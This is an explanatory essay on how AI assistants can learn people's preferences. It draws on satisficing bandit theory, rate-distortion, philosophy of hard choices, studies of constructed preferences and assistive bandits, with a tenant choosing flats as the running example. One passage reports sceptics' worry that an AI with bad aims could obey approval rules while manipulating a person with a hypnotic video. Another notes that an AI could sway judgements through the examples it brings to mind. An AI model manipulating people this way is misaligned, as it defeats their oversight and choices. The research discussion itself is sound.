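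In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) distinguish between needing a good enough average and needing each outcome to be good enough by itself. An animal that eats many small meals a day needs only a good enough average, because rich meals make up for poor ones. For cases where each outcome matters by itself, the paper sets a minimum for the single outcome and a minimum probability of reaching it. The second standard applies to someone signing a one-year lease, because a tenant who hates flat A is no better off when other tenants love it.

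Their definition also specifies how confident the agent must be before it accepts an option as good enough. An agent that requires certainty never stops exploring, because a finite number of noisy trials can't provide it, but one that accepts a small chance δ of being wrong eventually settles. In the flats example, with a standard of 80, an AI that needed only 55% confidence would take A without asking, while one that needed 90% would ask. The target-seeking agents described earlier also work with expected results, so they would need an extra criterion, such as predictability, to avoid flats like A.

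### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a way to measure how much an AI has to learn. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The tenant's type carries slightly less, because the AI already leans towards quiet:

−0.6 · log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 · log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

An AI that must find the best flat for this tenant needs all 0.97 bits. An AI that can settle for C needs none.

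*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows that the saving can be much larger when there are many options. For example, an agent might face a million options, each with a reward that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and learn an option's reward by trying it once. To find the best, it may have to try nearly all of them. If it stops at the first reward of 0.9 or more, it needs about ten tries, and it would still need about ten with a billion options. Identifying the best of a million options takes about 20 bits of information, while identifying the first one that is good enough takes about 4.7.

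Russo and Van Roy connect this to *rate-distortion theory*, which asks how far a message can shrink if the receiver tolerates some error. Let θ be the person's preferences and Ã the option the AI chooses. The least information the AI needs is

R(D) = min I(Ã; θ), subject to E[best score − score of Ã] ≤ D

Here I(Ã; θ) is the number of bits about the person's preferences that the choice reflects, and D is how far, on average, the designer will let the choice fall short of the best option. As D grows, R(D) falls or stays level, so a looser target never needs more information.

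For the flats, the AI needs 0.97 bits to reach a shortfall of zero. At D = 18 it needs no information, because A falls short of the ideal by 18 points on average. The tenant's 80%-reliable answer carries about 0.27 bits and cuts the average shortfall nearly in half, from 18 points to 9.6. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, note that the curve relating information to shortfall is always convex, so the last points of shortfall take the most information to remove.

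D is an average, though, which brings back the trouble with flat A. An AI that tolerated an average shortfall of 18 could take A and leave a commuting tenant 45 points short. Arumugam and Van Roy's own agent uses a different measure. It works out for itself what to learn, by minimizing

bits needed + β · (expected squared shortfall)

Squaring makes large shortfalls count for more. Flat A then scores 0.4 · 45² = 810 and C scores 0.6 · 20² + 0.4 · 25² = 490, so this small change in the formula reverses the choice, and an agent with no information would prefer C. The designer also has to set β, which determines how much a shortfall matters compared with the information needed to avoid it. Setting β is much the same as deciding what is good enough.

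How much trouble an AI should take to learn what people want depends on more than the number of bits it needs. Russo and Van Roy point out that in communication every bit takes the same effort to send, while a learner may need far more effort to get some bits than others. For example, a tenant might reveal their type by answering a question or by living above a bar for a month. An AI can at least avoid gathering bits it doesn't need. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) proposes learning a person's preferences only as far as they affect what the system would do, such as how it would rank the available plans. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that similarly learns about people's biases where they matter for its decisions.

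A single answer may also become outdated. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) covers cases where the unknown keeps changing. The agent then has to keep acquiring information, though at a lower rate if it can tolerate a larger shortfall.

### Helping before the goal is clear

An AI assistant can help with parts of a task without knowing everything the person wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to help someone build a house in the game Minecraft without showing it the plan. If all of the more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans were equally likely, identifying the right one would take over 1,300 bits of information. The assistant doesn't need most of that information to dig out a foundation after the human has marked its outline, but it needs far more specific information to add the final decorations.

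In tests, a simulated builder working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 actions. The builder and assistant together completed about 80%, and the builder needed only 158 actions. An assistant trained by a more standard method built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think this was because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points, so it learned to leave the blocks alone.

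The successful assistant sometimes guessed wrong too. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. Guessing and then being corrected is an easy way to learn what someone wants if mistakes can be undone quickly, as they can with blocks. It works less well for a decision like signing a lease, which can take a year to get out of.

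### The standard is also unknown

So far the AI has known whether the tenant's standard was 65 or 80. Suppose instead that it assigns probability 0.7 to 65 and 0.3 to 80, regardless of the tenant's type. If it asks nothing, its best choice is C, which succeeds with probability 0.7.

In this case, the satisficing AI does better to ask what a maximizer would ask, which is whether the tenant cares more about quiet or the commute. It can then choose a flat that scores 90 or 95, which is good enough whether the tenant's standard is 65 or 80. If it instead asks "What would be good enough for you?", its chance of success is 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.88, because it takes C if the answer is 65 but has to take A if the answer is 80, and A may fall short.

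An AI needs less information about someone's priorities if it knows that their standard is modest. If it doesn't know the standard, the safest way to meet it may be to look for the best option, which weakens the case for satisficing as a way to leave people alone. With a million options, looking for the best one is hopeless, and asking about the standard becomes much more useful because the AI would then know whether to expect ten tries or a hundred.

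Some standards are easy to learn because they come from a need. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give the example of an animal that must find food about once every two days, so its feeding ground must provide food at least half the time. They prove that a simple satisficing learner will eventually settle on an option above its aspiration level if there is one, but the learner has to be given that level. A tenant's maximum rent also comes from a need, and an AI could work it out from a bank statement. How much noise the tenant can tolerate is harder to find out, and their answer may change once the AI has made searching easier.

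High stakes also reduce the saving. A patient choosing between treatments for a serious illness may not accept anything clearly worse than the best available, in which case a satisficing AI has the same task as a maximizer. High stakes call for more confidence, too. In the analysis by Reverdy and colleagues, the number of trials needed to rule out an inadequate option grows at least in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the allowed probability of error and ε is how far the option falls below the standard. Going from 90% to 99.9% confidence triples this number, while halving ε quadruples it. Close calls therefore add more trials than caution does, at least when errors are random.

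### Can partial knowledge of values be enough?

Some alignment researchers argue that, to be safe, a powerful AI would need nearly complete knowledge of human values and the ability to work out how those values apply in new situations, which is called *value extrapolation*. Others reply that a well-motivated AI could ask people what they want instead. It would explain the options and their consequences, and if a person's answer depended on the wording of the question, it would ask how they wanted the question worded.

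The sceptics respond that knowing when to ask already requires knowledge of values. A robot that asks "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually wasting time, but the question is vital if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. The objection is good, and it applies directly to the value of information. The AI could work out that its question was worth 18 points only because it already had the scores. If a robot's scores don't include harm to cats, it will calculate that asking about the six centimetres is worth nothing.

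However, people help each other all the time without a full theory of each other's values. A careful person might even be able to help an alien, making mistakes but no catastrophic ones, by acting very conservatively until they had learned how the alien thinks. The sceptics doubt that the person could learn this from what the alien does and says, because the person would interpret everything through human assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result partly supports the sceptics, since it shows that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, but it doesn't show that a learner with some correct starting assumptions would fail.

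The sceptics also worry that an AI with bad aims could follow a rule about asking for approval to the letter and still manipulate people, for instance by making an ordinary-looking video whose colours hypnotize the one person watching. That is a reason not to rely on asking alone, but better knowledge of human values would not restrain such an AI either.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that doesn't estimate what a person wants, partly because a slightly wrong estimate can lead to serious harm. The assistant instead aims to increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly their ability to influence what happens. A housing assistant built this way might look for a lease with a short notice period. That would help a tenant who is unsure, but it wouldn't tell them which flat to take, and some tenants would rather have the security of a long lease.

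Both sides of the dispute accept that an AI can do without a complete list of human values if it has enough background knowledge to work out the rest when needed. That background is easy to underestimate in the flats example. The AI lacks only 0.97 bits because it already knows that quiet and commuting are what matter, how each flat would suit each type of tenant, and that nothing else would make C unacceptable. If the tenant uses a wheelchair and C is on the fourth floor without a lift, taking C without asking is a serious mistake. An open question such as "Is there anything that would rule a flat out?" could prevent it, but the AI can't calculate the value of asking it from a table that doesn't include wheelchair use.

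## Do people have settled preferences for an AI to clarify?

The AI could assign 0.6 to quiet whether the tenant knows what they want, hasn't worked it out yet, or hasn't yet formed a preference. A question from the AI has a different effect in each case.

If the tenant once lived above a bar and has sworn never to do it again, the AI discovers a preference the tenant already had. Another tenant may never have compared quiet with commuting, but works from home four days a week and wakes at the slightest noise. Prompting this tenant to reflect would help form a preference for quiet, although their habits and dislikes already determine what it will be. A third tenant loves both silent evenings and being home by half past five. If a question gets a firm answer from them, it has partly created the preference.

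The tenant who works from home would choose quiet whether they began by picturing their evenings or their mornings. For the tenant who loves both options, the starting point could decide the answer. Theories that treat someone's real preferences as those they would have after ideal reflection need different starting points to lead to the same answer. It is hard to tell these tenants apart because nobody can make the same person start fresh from both points. Researchers can, however, give similar people different starting points, or ask the same person the same question again.

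### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some choices stay open even when the person knows everything relevant. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, considers cases where each option is better in some ways and neither seems at least as good overall. Her main tool is the *Small Improvement Argument*. Applied to a quiet flat and a flat near work, it goes like this:

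1. The tenant judges that neither flat is better than the other.
2. The quiet flat would be better if the rent were 20 euros lower.
3. Even with the lower rent, the quiet flat would not be better than the flat near work.

If the two flats were equally good, anything better than the quiet flat would also be better than the flat near work. This contradicts the third judgement, so the flats are not equally good. Since neither is better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) holds between them.

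Some philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, conclude that the options in such cases are incomparable. Others, such as John Broome, think it is vague which is better. Chang thinks the options are *on a par*, meaning that they differ considerably in quality but neither is better. She counts this as a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal. She argues that careers and places to live must be comparable, because people choose between them rationally and couldn't do so if they were incomparable.

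Another explanation is that the tenant just doesn't know which flat is better. Chang replies that someone who has tasted both the lemon sorbet and the apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to them, yet adding whipped cream to the pie may still not settle the choice. That is convincing for desserts, but a tenant who has lived in neither flat has no such authority, and a small discount would also fail to move someone who hadn't yet worked out what they wanted. An AI could therefore use a discount to rule out a tie, but not to find out whether more thought would settle the question.

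People still have to choose when options are on a par. Chang says they can commit to something about one option, such as the financial security of a legal career, and give themselves a new reason to choose it. Or they can drift into an option because it is easiest or will please their parents. Critics reply that parity leaves the final choice as arbitrary as incomparability did. Wang (2024), in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, considers what follows if all reasons depend on desires. In a hard choice the person doesn't desire either option more, so deliberation can give them more reason to choose one only if it leads them to desire that one more. On this view, even a prompt that adds no facts can settle the choice only if it changes what the person wants.

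### People who would rather toss a coin

Surveys usually make people choose, which hides their indecision. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups 15 made-up cases in which two patients needed a kidney and only one was available. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so about 30% of the time.

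Many participants who chose a coin flip seem to have leaned toward one patient but preferred not to decide. In the group that had to choose, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each case. In the group that could flip a coin, the figure is 77% if the coin flips are split evenly between the patients and 89% if they are left out. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient if participants had been required to choose. That share would have been about 50% if a coin flip meant that the patients seemed equal.

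McElfresh and colleagues model several reasons for indecision, each with a threshold λ. The difference in value between the options may be smaller than λ, both options may be worth less than λ, or neither option may beat the other on every feature. In the second case, λ works like an aspiration level, the minimum value a person will accept. For example, a tenant may be unable to choose between two flats because neither is good enough. The AI should then look for another flat instead of asking more questions about quiet and commuting.

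The paper treats parity as a difference too small to produce a preference, but Chang means something else. A small discount on one option would settle a near tie, and her argument depends on cases where such a discount doesn't settle the choice.

### Forming a preference while answering

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced some of the best-known evidence for constructed preferences. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90. Many chose the likely win but asked a higher price to sell the long shot. Slovic's explanation was that people focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing.

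This result has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit it in 1979, but found the same reversals even when participants played for real money. An AI could run into the same problem if it asked a tenant to choose between two flats and then asked how much rent they would pay for each. If the answers conflicted, neither would obviously be the tenant's real preference.

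Several theories attribute such effects to what comes to mind. According to *query theory*, developed by Eric Johnson, Elke Weber and colleagues, people ask themselves questions one at a time, and answering the first makes it harder to recall answers to the next. Someone selling a mug thinks first about reasons to keep it, while someone offered a choice between the mug and money thinks first about the money. This would explain why sellers usually ask for more money than people given the choice would accept instead of the mug. Johnson and colleagues found that changing the order of the questions could remove this gap.

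*Decision by sampling* is a theory by Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown that people judge an amount by its rank among the few examples they happen to think of. Suppose a tenant is considering a 40-minute commute. If they think of friends who travel for 35, 50, 60, 70 and 90 minutes, 40 minutes is shorter than four of the five and seems good. If they think of friends who travel for 10, 15, 20, 25 and 45 minutes, it is shorter than only one and seems bad. An AI could therefore change the tenant's judgement by reminding them of different friends, without changing how much they dislike travelling.

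### The same question several times

If people construct some preferences as they answer, their answers should vary most when the trade-offs are hard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how much answers vary by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs.

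The analysis covers only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks. On average, they gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

If the participants had answered by tossing a coin, they would have departed from their more common answer about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings, so their answers were far from random. But if someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time. A system that asked them three times and took the majority answer would get their usual one about 90% of the time, provided their departures from it were independent.

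Slower answers were slightly less stable, even after the analysis allowed for how difficult each pair was. This complicates Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that an AI should give more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. Someone may take a long time because they are being careful, or because they can't find an answer.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person was weighing the features differently. The models agreed slightly less as more time passed between sessions (a correlation of −0.12). People differed a good deal in how they changed:

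- The 147 people with both stable answers and stable models started with fairly simple rules, which became simpler as they relied more on their most important feature.
- Another 49 people also simplified their rules and gave stable answers, but their models changed more between sessions.
- Another 55 kept weighing many features in much the same way, but their answers to the repeated pairs varied.
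- The remaining 153 used many features and changed the weights considerably. They also answered faster than the group of 55, so some of their changes may have come from haste.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. When a model was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an older language model, trained on everyone's answers, but this model made more errors for every group. In three of the four tests, models trained on one session also got worse at predicting the least stable group's later answers.

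An AI that relied on the earliest answers would soon be out of date for some of these people, but updating to the latest answers might be no better. People may have simplified their rules because they were tired, in which case the AI should keep to their earlier answers, or because practice helped them see what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. It isn't possible to tell which happened from the choices alone. The study also covered less than two weeks and used imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about how people's views change over years or after a real decision.

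### Asking for reasons can change the answer

Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. That would help if people could report what influences their choices, but an older experiment found that giving reasons can change what people choose.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three showed humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and, while nobody was watching, chose one to take home.

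Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, the researchers phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied overall, although both groups had liked their posters equally when they picked them.

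Wilson and colleagues think people find it hard to put into words what makes a Monet appealing but easy to say something nice about a funny cat. The women adopted the view their reasons implied, and their usual taste returned once the poster was on the wall. The reasons they wrote down closely matched their ratings. The effect seemed strongest among women who had taken few art courses, perhaps because they had less idea what to say about a painting.

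The evidence for this explanation is thin. It predicts regret among women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster, but only six of them answered the phone call. Women who gave reasons but took a painting also seemed less satisfied than those who took a painting without giving reasons, which the explanation doesn't predict. With 43 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In related experiments, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students who analysed why they liked different strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who didn't. But students needn't share experts' tastes. Later satisfaction is a better test of whether someone chose well for themselves, so the poster experiment is more relevant here despite its size.

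Some psychologists went further and claimed that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them and do something else for a while. But the experiments in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* found no benefit from unconscious thought. According to Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argue in a 2023 book that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. These failures count against a general rule that people choose better by thinking less, but they don't refute the poster experiment, which compared people who explained their tastes with people who didn't.

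The kind of prompt may matter more than the amount of thought. Wilson and colleagues report that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way explaining it does. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, participants who imagined regret before a risky choice were more satisfied with their choice than the others were, averaging about 4.5 against 3.85. An AI might therefore do better to ask the tenant to imagine a Tuesday night in each flat than to ask why they like each one. Nobody in these experiments was choosing a home, so this is only a reasonable guess.

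### Coming to like what one has chosen

Many systems learn preferences by asking people to choose between two options, and choosing may change what people like. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, several studies have found that people like options more after selecting them and less after rejecting them.

Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that ratings are imprecise and that a choice reveals information the ratings missed. Someone who rates two posters equally but likes one slightly more will tend to choose that one, and may rate it higher the next time even if their preferences never changed.

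Random choices avoid this problem because they reveal nothing about what the person already liked. In one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people chose blindly between two faces they had liked equally. Afterwards, they rated the chosen faces higher, even once they knew that their choices had been random. Their ratings of the other faces hardly changed. The experiment was small, but it supports the idea that choosing something can make people like it more.

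People may also work out what they like from what they believe they chose. Johansson et al. (2013) asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In such studies, people often explain why they chose the option they had in fact rejected. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people learn about their own preferences much as they learn about other people's, by observing behaviour and making sense of it afterwards.

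It isn't clear how long these changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one older study in which people's increased liking for books they had chosen lasted for the full half-hour of testing, and another in which changes in job ratings had disappeared after 90 minutes. If the effect fades within 90 minutes, a few practice choices would do little harm to a tenant who signs a lease the following week. The risk would be greater if an AI asked for a choice and booked the flat straight away.

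### What more thinking can improve

Theories of *evidence accumulation* offer a rough way to work out when more deliberation helps. In a simple version, considerations come to mind one at a time, and each gives one point to quiet or one to the commute. The person decides when either side leads by k points. If each consideration favours quiet with probability p, the chance of choosing quiet is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

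A hasty tenant might stop at a lead of 2, and a careful one at a lead of 5.

| Probability that a consideration favours quiet | Chance of choosing quiet, hasty tenant | Chance of choosing quiet, careful tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

If 60% of the considerations favour quiet, taking more care makes the tenant more consistent. If the considerations are evenly balanced, the careful tenant goes through 25 of them on average instead of four, but is still equally likely to end up with either option. The choice may not feel random, because by the end they will have five more considerations on one side than the other. The model also predicts that close decisions will be slow and unstable, which fits the pattern in the kidney study.

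More thought leads to worse choices if the considerations that come to mind don't reflect what matters to the person. Suppose 60% of what matters to the tenant favours quiet. An AI then asks for reasons, and the tenant finds minutes of travel easier to put into words than the pleasure of a silent evening. If only 40% of the considerations that come to mind now favour quiet, the tenant is less likely to choose it after thinking carefully than after deciding quickly.

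Real considerations differ in importance, and people often repeat the same one, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Still, an AI can expect more deliberation to help when someone has answered hastily and knows the subject well enough to think of the important points. It can't assume that the person has a truer preference, or that a longer conversation would reveal it.

An AI could check whether a tenant's preference is settled by asking again a few days later, this time asking about the commute first if it began with quiet before. If the tenant gives the same answer, the AI has better grounds for acting on it, though the tenant may only be remembering what they said before. If the answer changes with the order, the AI shouldn't treat either answer as what the tenant wanted all along.

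## What can an AI learn by choosing which options people see and try?

An AI can test a tenant's answer by asking the same question in two orders. It could also let the tenant choose while it varies the options, by listing the flats in a different order, leaving some out, or arranging for the tenant to spend a month in one. Each change can produce a choice the AI would not otherwise have seen, but the AI still has to interpret that choice.

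### What choices leave open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the result mentioned earlier, that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes. The proof describes a person by a reward function R, which records how much they want each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

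Suppose a tenant always takes the quietest flat on offer. At least three descriptions fit:

- She wants quiet, and she is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants noise, and she reliably picks the flat she will like least.
- She doesn't care which flat she gets, and takes the quietest one out of habit.

Showing her more flats doesn't help, because all three descriptions predict the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An observer therefore can't identify the reward function from behaviour alone, even if they know what the person would do in every possible situation.

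Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The second description is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both what the tenant wants and how she pursues it. The third is simpler than any realistic account of a person's biases. (This depends on how one measures simplicity. The paper concedes that someone could invent a programming language in which the right description happened to be the shortest.)

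To rule out the absurd descriptions, designers have to build in an assumption about how people choose. What an AI learns from rearranging the options then depends on that assumption.

### Changing the order

Assume first that the tenant is a satisficer, who looks at flats one at a time and takes the first one that meets her standard. She cares mostly about quiet, so flat A scores 90 for her, B scores 40 and C scores 70. The table shows, for each of the six orders in which the flats can appear, which one she would take if her standard were 65 or 80, and which one a tenant who cared mostly about the commute would take with a standard of 65.

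| Order of flats | Quiet, standard 65 | Quiet, standard 80 | Commute, standard 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A | B |
| A, C, B | A | A | C |
| B, A, C | A | A | B |
| B, C, A | C | A | B |
| C, A, B | C | A | C |
| C, B, A | C | A | C |

With a standard of 65, the quiet tenant takes A in three of the six orders, C in the other three, and B in none. From this the AI can tell that A and C are good enough for her and B is not. It could learn the same thing from just two orders. If it lists B first and A second, she passes over B and takes A, and if it lists C first, she takes C.

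The AI hasn't learned that she would be happier in A. Her choice between A and C depends entirely on which comes first, so whoever sets the order decides where she lives. If the AI puts C first, she loses 20 points but signs the lease just as readily, so her choices don't reveal the loss.

*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) shows that this is a limit on what anyone could learn from such a person, however many choices they observed. The paper studies *nudges*, which try to improve people's choices by changing the frame (the way a choice is presented) without removing any options. In its model, the person has a true ranking of the options, and a rule combines the ranking with the frame to produce the choices an observer sees. The observer knows the rule and tries to infer the ranking from those choices.

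For a satisficer, the rankings "A, then C, then B" and "C, then A, then B" lead to the same choices whatever order the options are listed in. Listing A first is best under one ranking and listing C first is best under the other, so the observer can't identify the best order. Benkert and Netzer prove that however many of a satisficer's choices the observer has seen, it can't rule out even one order as worse than another. The same is true of someone who always takes whichever of two options is marked as the default.

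Their satisficer does reveal some of her preferences. If she reaches the end of a list without finding anything acceptable, she takes the best option she saw. Suppose the only flats left are B and a damp basement, D, which scores 30 for her. She takes B whichever comes first. An AI could therefore learn how she ranks the unacceptable flats, but not the acceptable ones.

The result assumes that her standard stays the same and that at least two options meet it. If the AI made viewings so easy that her standard rose from 65 to 80, she would take A in all six orders. The AI would then know that she preferred A to C, but it would have learned this by making her harder to satisfy.

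### When people compare what is in front of them

The prospects for learning the tenant's preferences are much better if she overlooks some flats but compares the ones she sees. Benkert and Netzer describe someone using a search engine that shows two options on the first page and two on the second. If any option on the first page is still available, she takes the best available one and never looks at the second page.

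Suppose the AI puts A and B on the first page. She takes A if it is available and B if A is gone. When both are gone, she turns the page and takes C over D. The AI learns that she prefers A to B and C to D. Next it puts A and D on the first page, and learns in the same way that she prefers A to D and C to B. A and C must be her two favourites, so the AI can put them both on the first page. It hasn't learned which of the two she prefers, but it doesn't need to, because she will compare them herself.

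In this model, two or three arrangements of the pages are always enough, however many options there are. With other ways of choosing, the observer may need up to m! − 1 frames to find the best of m options, which is 23 frames for four options and more than three million for ten.

An AI first has to know how a person chooses. A tenant who takes C when A is on the second page may have found C good enough, or she may never have seen A. The AI could check by putting both on the first page and swapping their order. A satisficer would take whichever came first, while someone who compares them would take A both times. The AI could also look at which listings she opened. Benkert and Netzer mention eye-tracking and browsing records as similar evidence.

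### Designing the choice

If an AI can rely on people to compare the options it shows them, it can choose the options that will reveal the most about their preferences. AI researchers call this *environment design*. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a maze with three goal squares. A person who knows the maze walks to the nearest goal, so an observer who keeps watching them in the same maze learns about only that goal. If the observer moves the walls so that a different goal is nearest, the person walks to that one and reveals it too.

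Their method chooses the environment in which the AI's current beliefs would serve the person worst. For each environment T, it calculates

min over plans of E[score of the best plan − score of the chosen plan]

where the expectation covers everything the AI thinks the person might want. It then picks the T for which this number is largest. Applied to pairs of flats, with a probability of 0.6 that the tenant cares mostly about quiet, the numbers are 8 for A and C, 10 for B and C, and 18 for A and B. The AI should therefore show the tenant A and B.

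Showing A and B is sensible if people make mistakes. Under the earlier Boltzmann model with β at 0.05, a quiet tenant would pick A about 92% of the time and a commuting tenant would pick B about 90% of the time. If the AI offered A and C instead, each type would pick the flat that suited them better only 73% of the time. Showing A and B also works for satisficers with a standard of 65, because each type finds only one of the two acceptable.

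For a pointless comparison, such as three flats above the same bar, the number would be close to zero. In experiments with mazes and simulated robots, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that choosing environments this way took fewer demonstrations and gave estimates that worked better in new environments. However, they assume that the person acts nearly optimally in every environment.

*CRED* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions of the form "Which of these two routes do you prefer?" The system keeps a range of guesses about what the person cares about, works out the best route under several of them, and asks the person to compare those routes. It also changes the map, so that it doesn't mistake a preference that depends on one set of streets for a general one. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports that the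 method needed fewer rounds of questions than previous methods, in simple grids and on real street maps, and that what the system learned transferred better to new maps.

A tenant who has never lived above a bar can't choose nearly optimally between A and B. A better comparison won't be enough for her, and she may have to try something.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model an assistant whose user is learning what they like. Imagine someone who works away from home one night a week and has an assistant that books her hotel. Each week goes as follows:

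1. She asks for a hotel, based on how she slept on earlier visits.
2. The assistant sees the request and books either that hotel or a different one.
3. She stays there and finds out how well she sleeps. The assistant knows where she stayed, but not how the night went.

The assistant tries to maximize the number of good nights over the whole period, but it never observes whether a night was good and has only her next request as evidence. In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, by contrast, the assistant cannot change the sequence of preferences, and the human sees their own preference at the start of each round, so trying an option would teach them nothing about what they want.

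If the traveller already knew which hotel was best and only occasionally asked for the wrong one, the assistant could book whichever hotel she had requested most often, and it would make only a limited number of mistakes however long the arrangement lasted. If she is still learning, the same policy can fail permanently. Suppose she knows one hotel where she sleeps well half the time and tries a new one where she would sleep well 70% of the time. There is a 30% chance that her first night there is bad. If it is, she asks for the familiar hotel, the assistant soon counts more requests for it and mistakes them for a settled preference, and neither of them may ever try the new one again.

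A better assistant books every hotel from time to time, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise books the one she has asked for most. Chan and colleagues prove that if she asks most often for the hotel with the best record so far, the share of nights she spends in the wrong hotel shrinks towards zero. The assistant helps by making her try hotels she would have given up on too early.

How much the assistant can help depends on how much it can learn from her requests. Suppose she asks for the same hotel again after a good night and for a random different one after a bad night. If she sleeps well 80% of the time in one hotel and 40% of the time in the other, then by herself she will keep spending a quarter of her nights in the worse hotel, because she leaves the better one after every bad night. But the assistant can tell from her requests exactly how each night went. It can use this record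 to work out which hotel is better and send her back there even when she has asked to leave. Chan and colleagues prove that, when every outcome is simply good or bad, an assistant can help this person do as well as the best possible learner who sees every outcome.

The traveller's rule is a kind of satisficing, since she stays at the same hotel whenever the last night was good enough. Her choices reveal her preferences because she goes back to each hotel many times, and the better one satisfies her more often. The satisficer who chose among flats never tried the ones she passed over, so her preferences stayed hidden.

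According to the paper, an assistant that picks the best of N options with an error probability of at most f needs requests that carry at least (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For 16 hotels and a 10% chance of error, that is 2.6 bits. Someone who learns well but makes erratic requests may therefore benefit less from an assistant than someone who learns badly but predictably.

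Chan and colleagues tested their assistants on simulated people facing four options for 50 rounds. The table shows how many good outcomes each kind of person gained or lost by having an assistant.

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant has the right model of them | Assistant assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
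| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they liked was worse than no assistant in four cases out of five. But a rough idea of how people learn may be enough to help them. An assistant trained for the first kind of learner also helped the next three, while one trained for the near-optimal learner made most of the others worse off.

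In one variant, the assistant began each round by either picking an option or letting the person pick. The trained assistant worked in three stages. It first picked options evenly, so that the person got to know all of them. Then it let the person choose and observed their choices. For the remaining rounds, it picked the option that seemed to be their favourite. An assistant trained for someone who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

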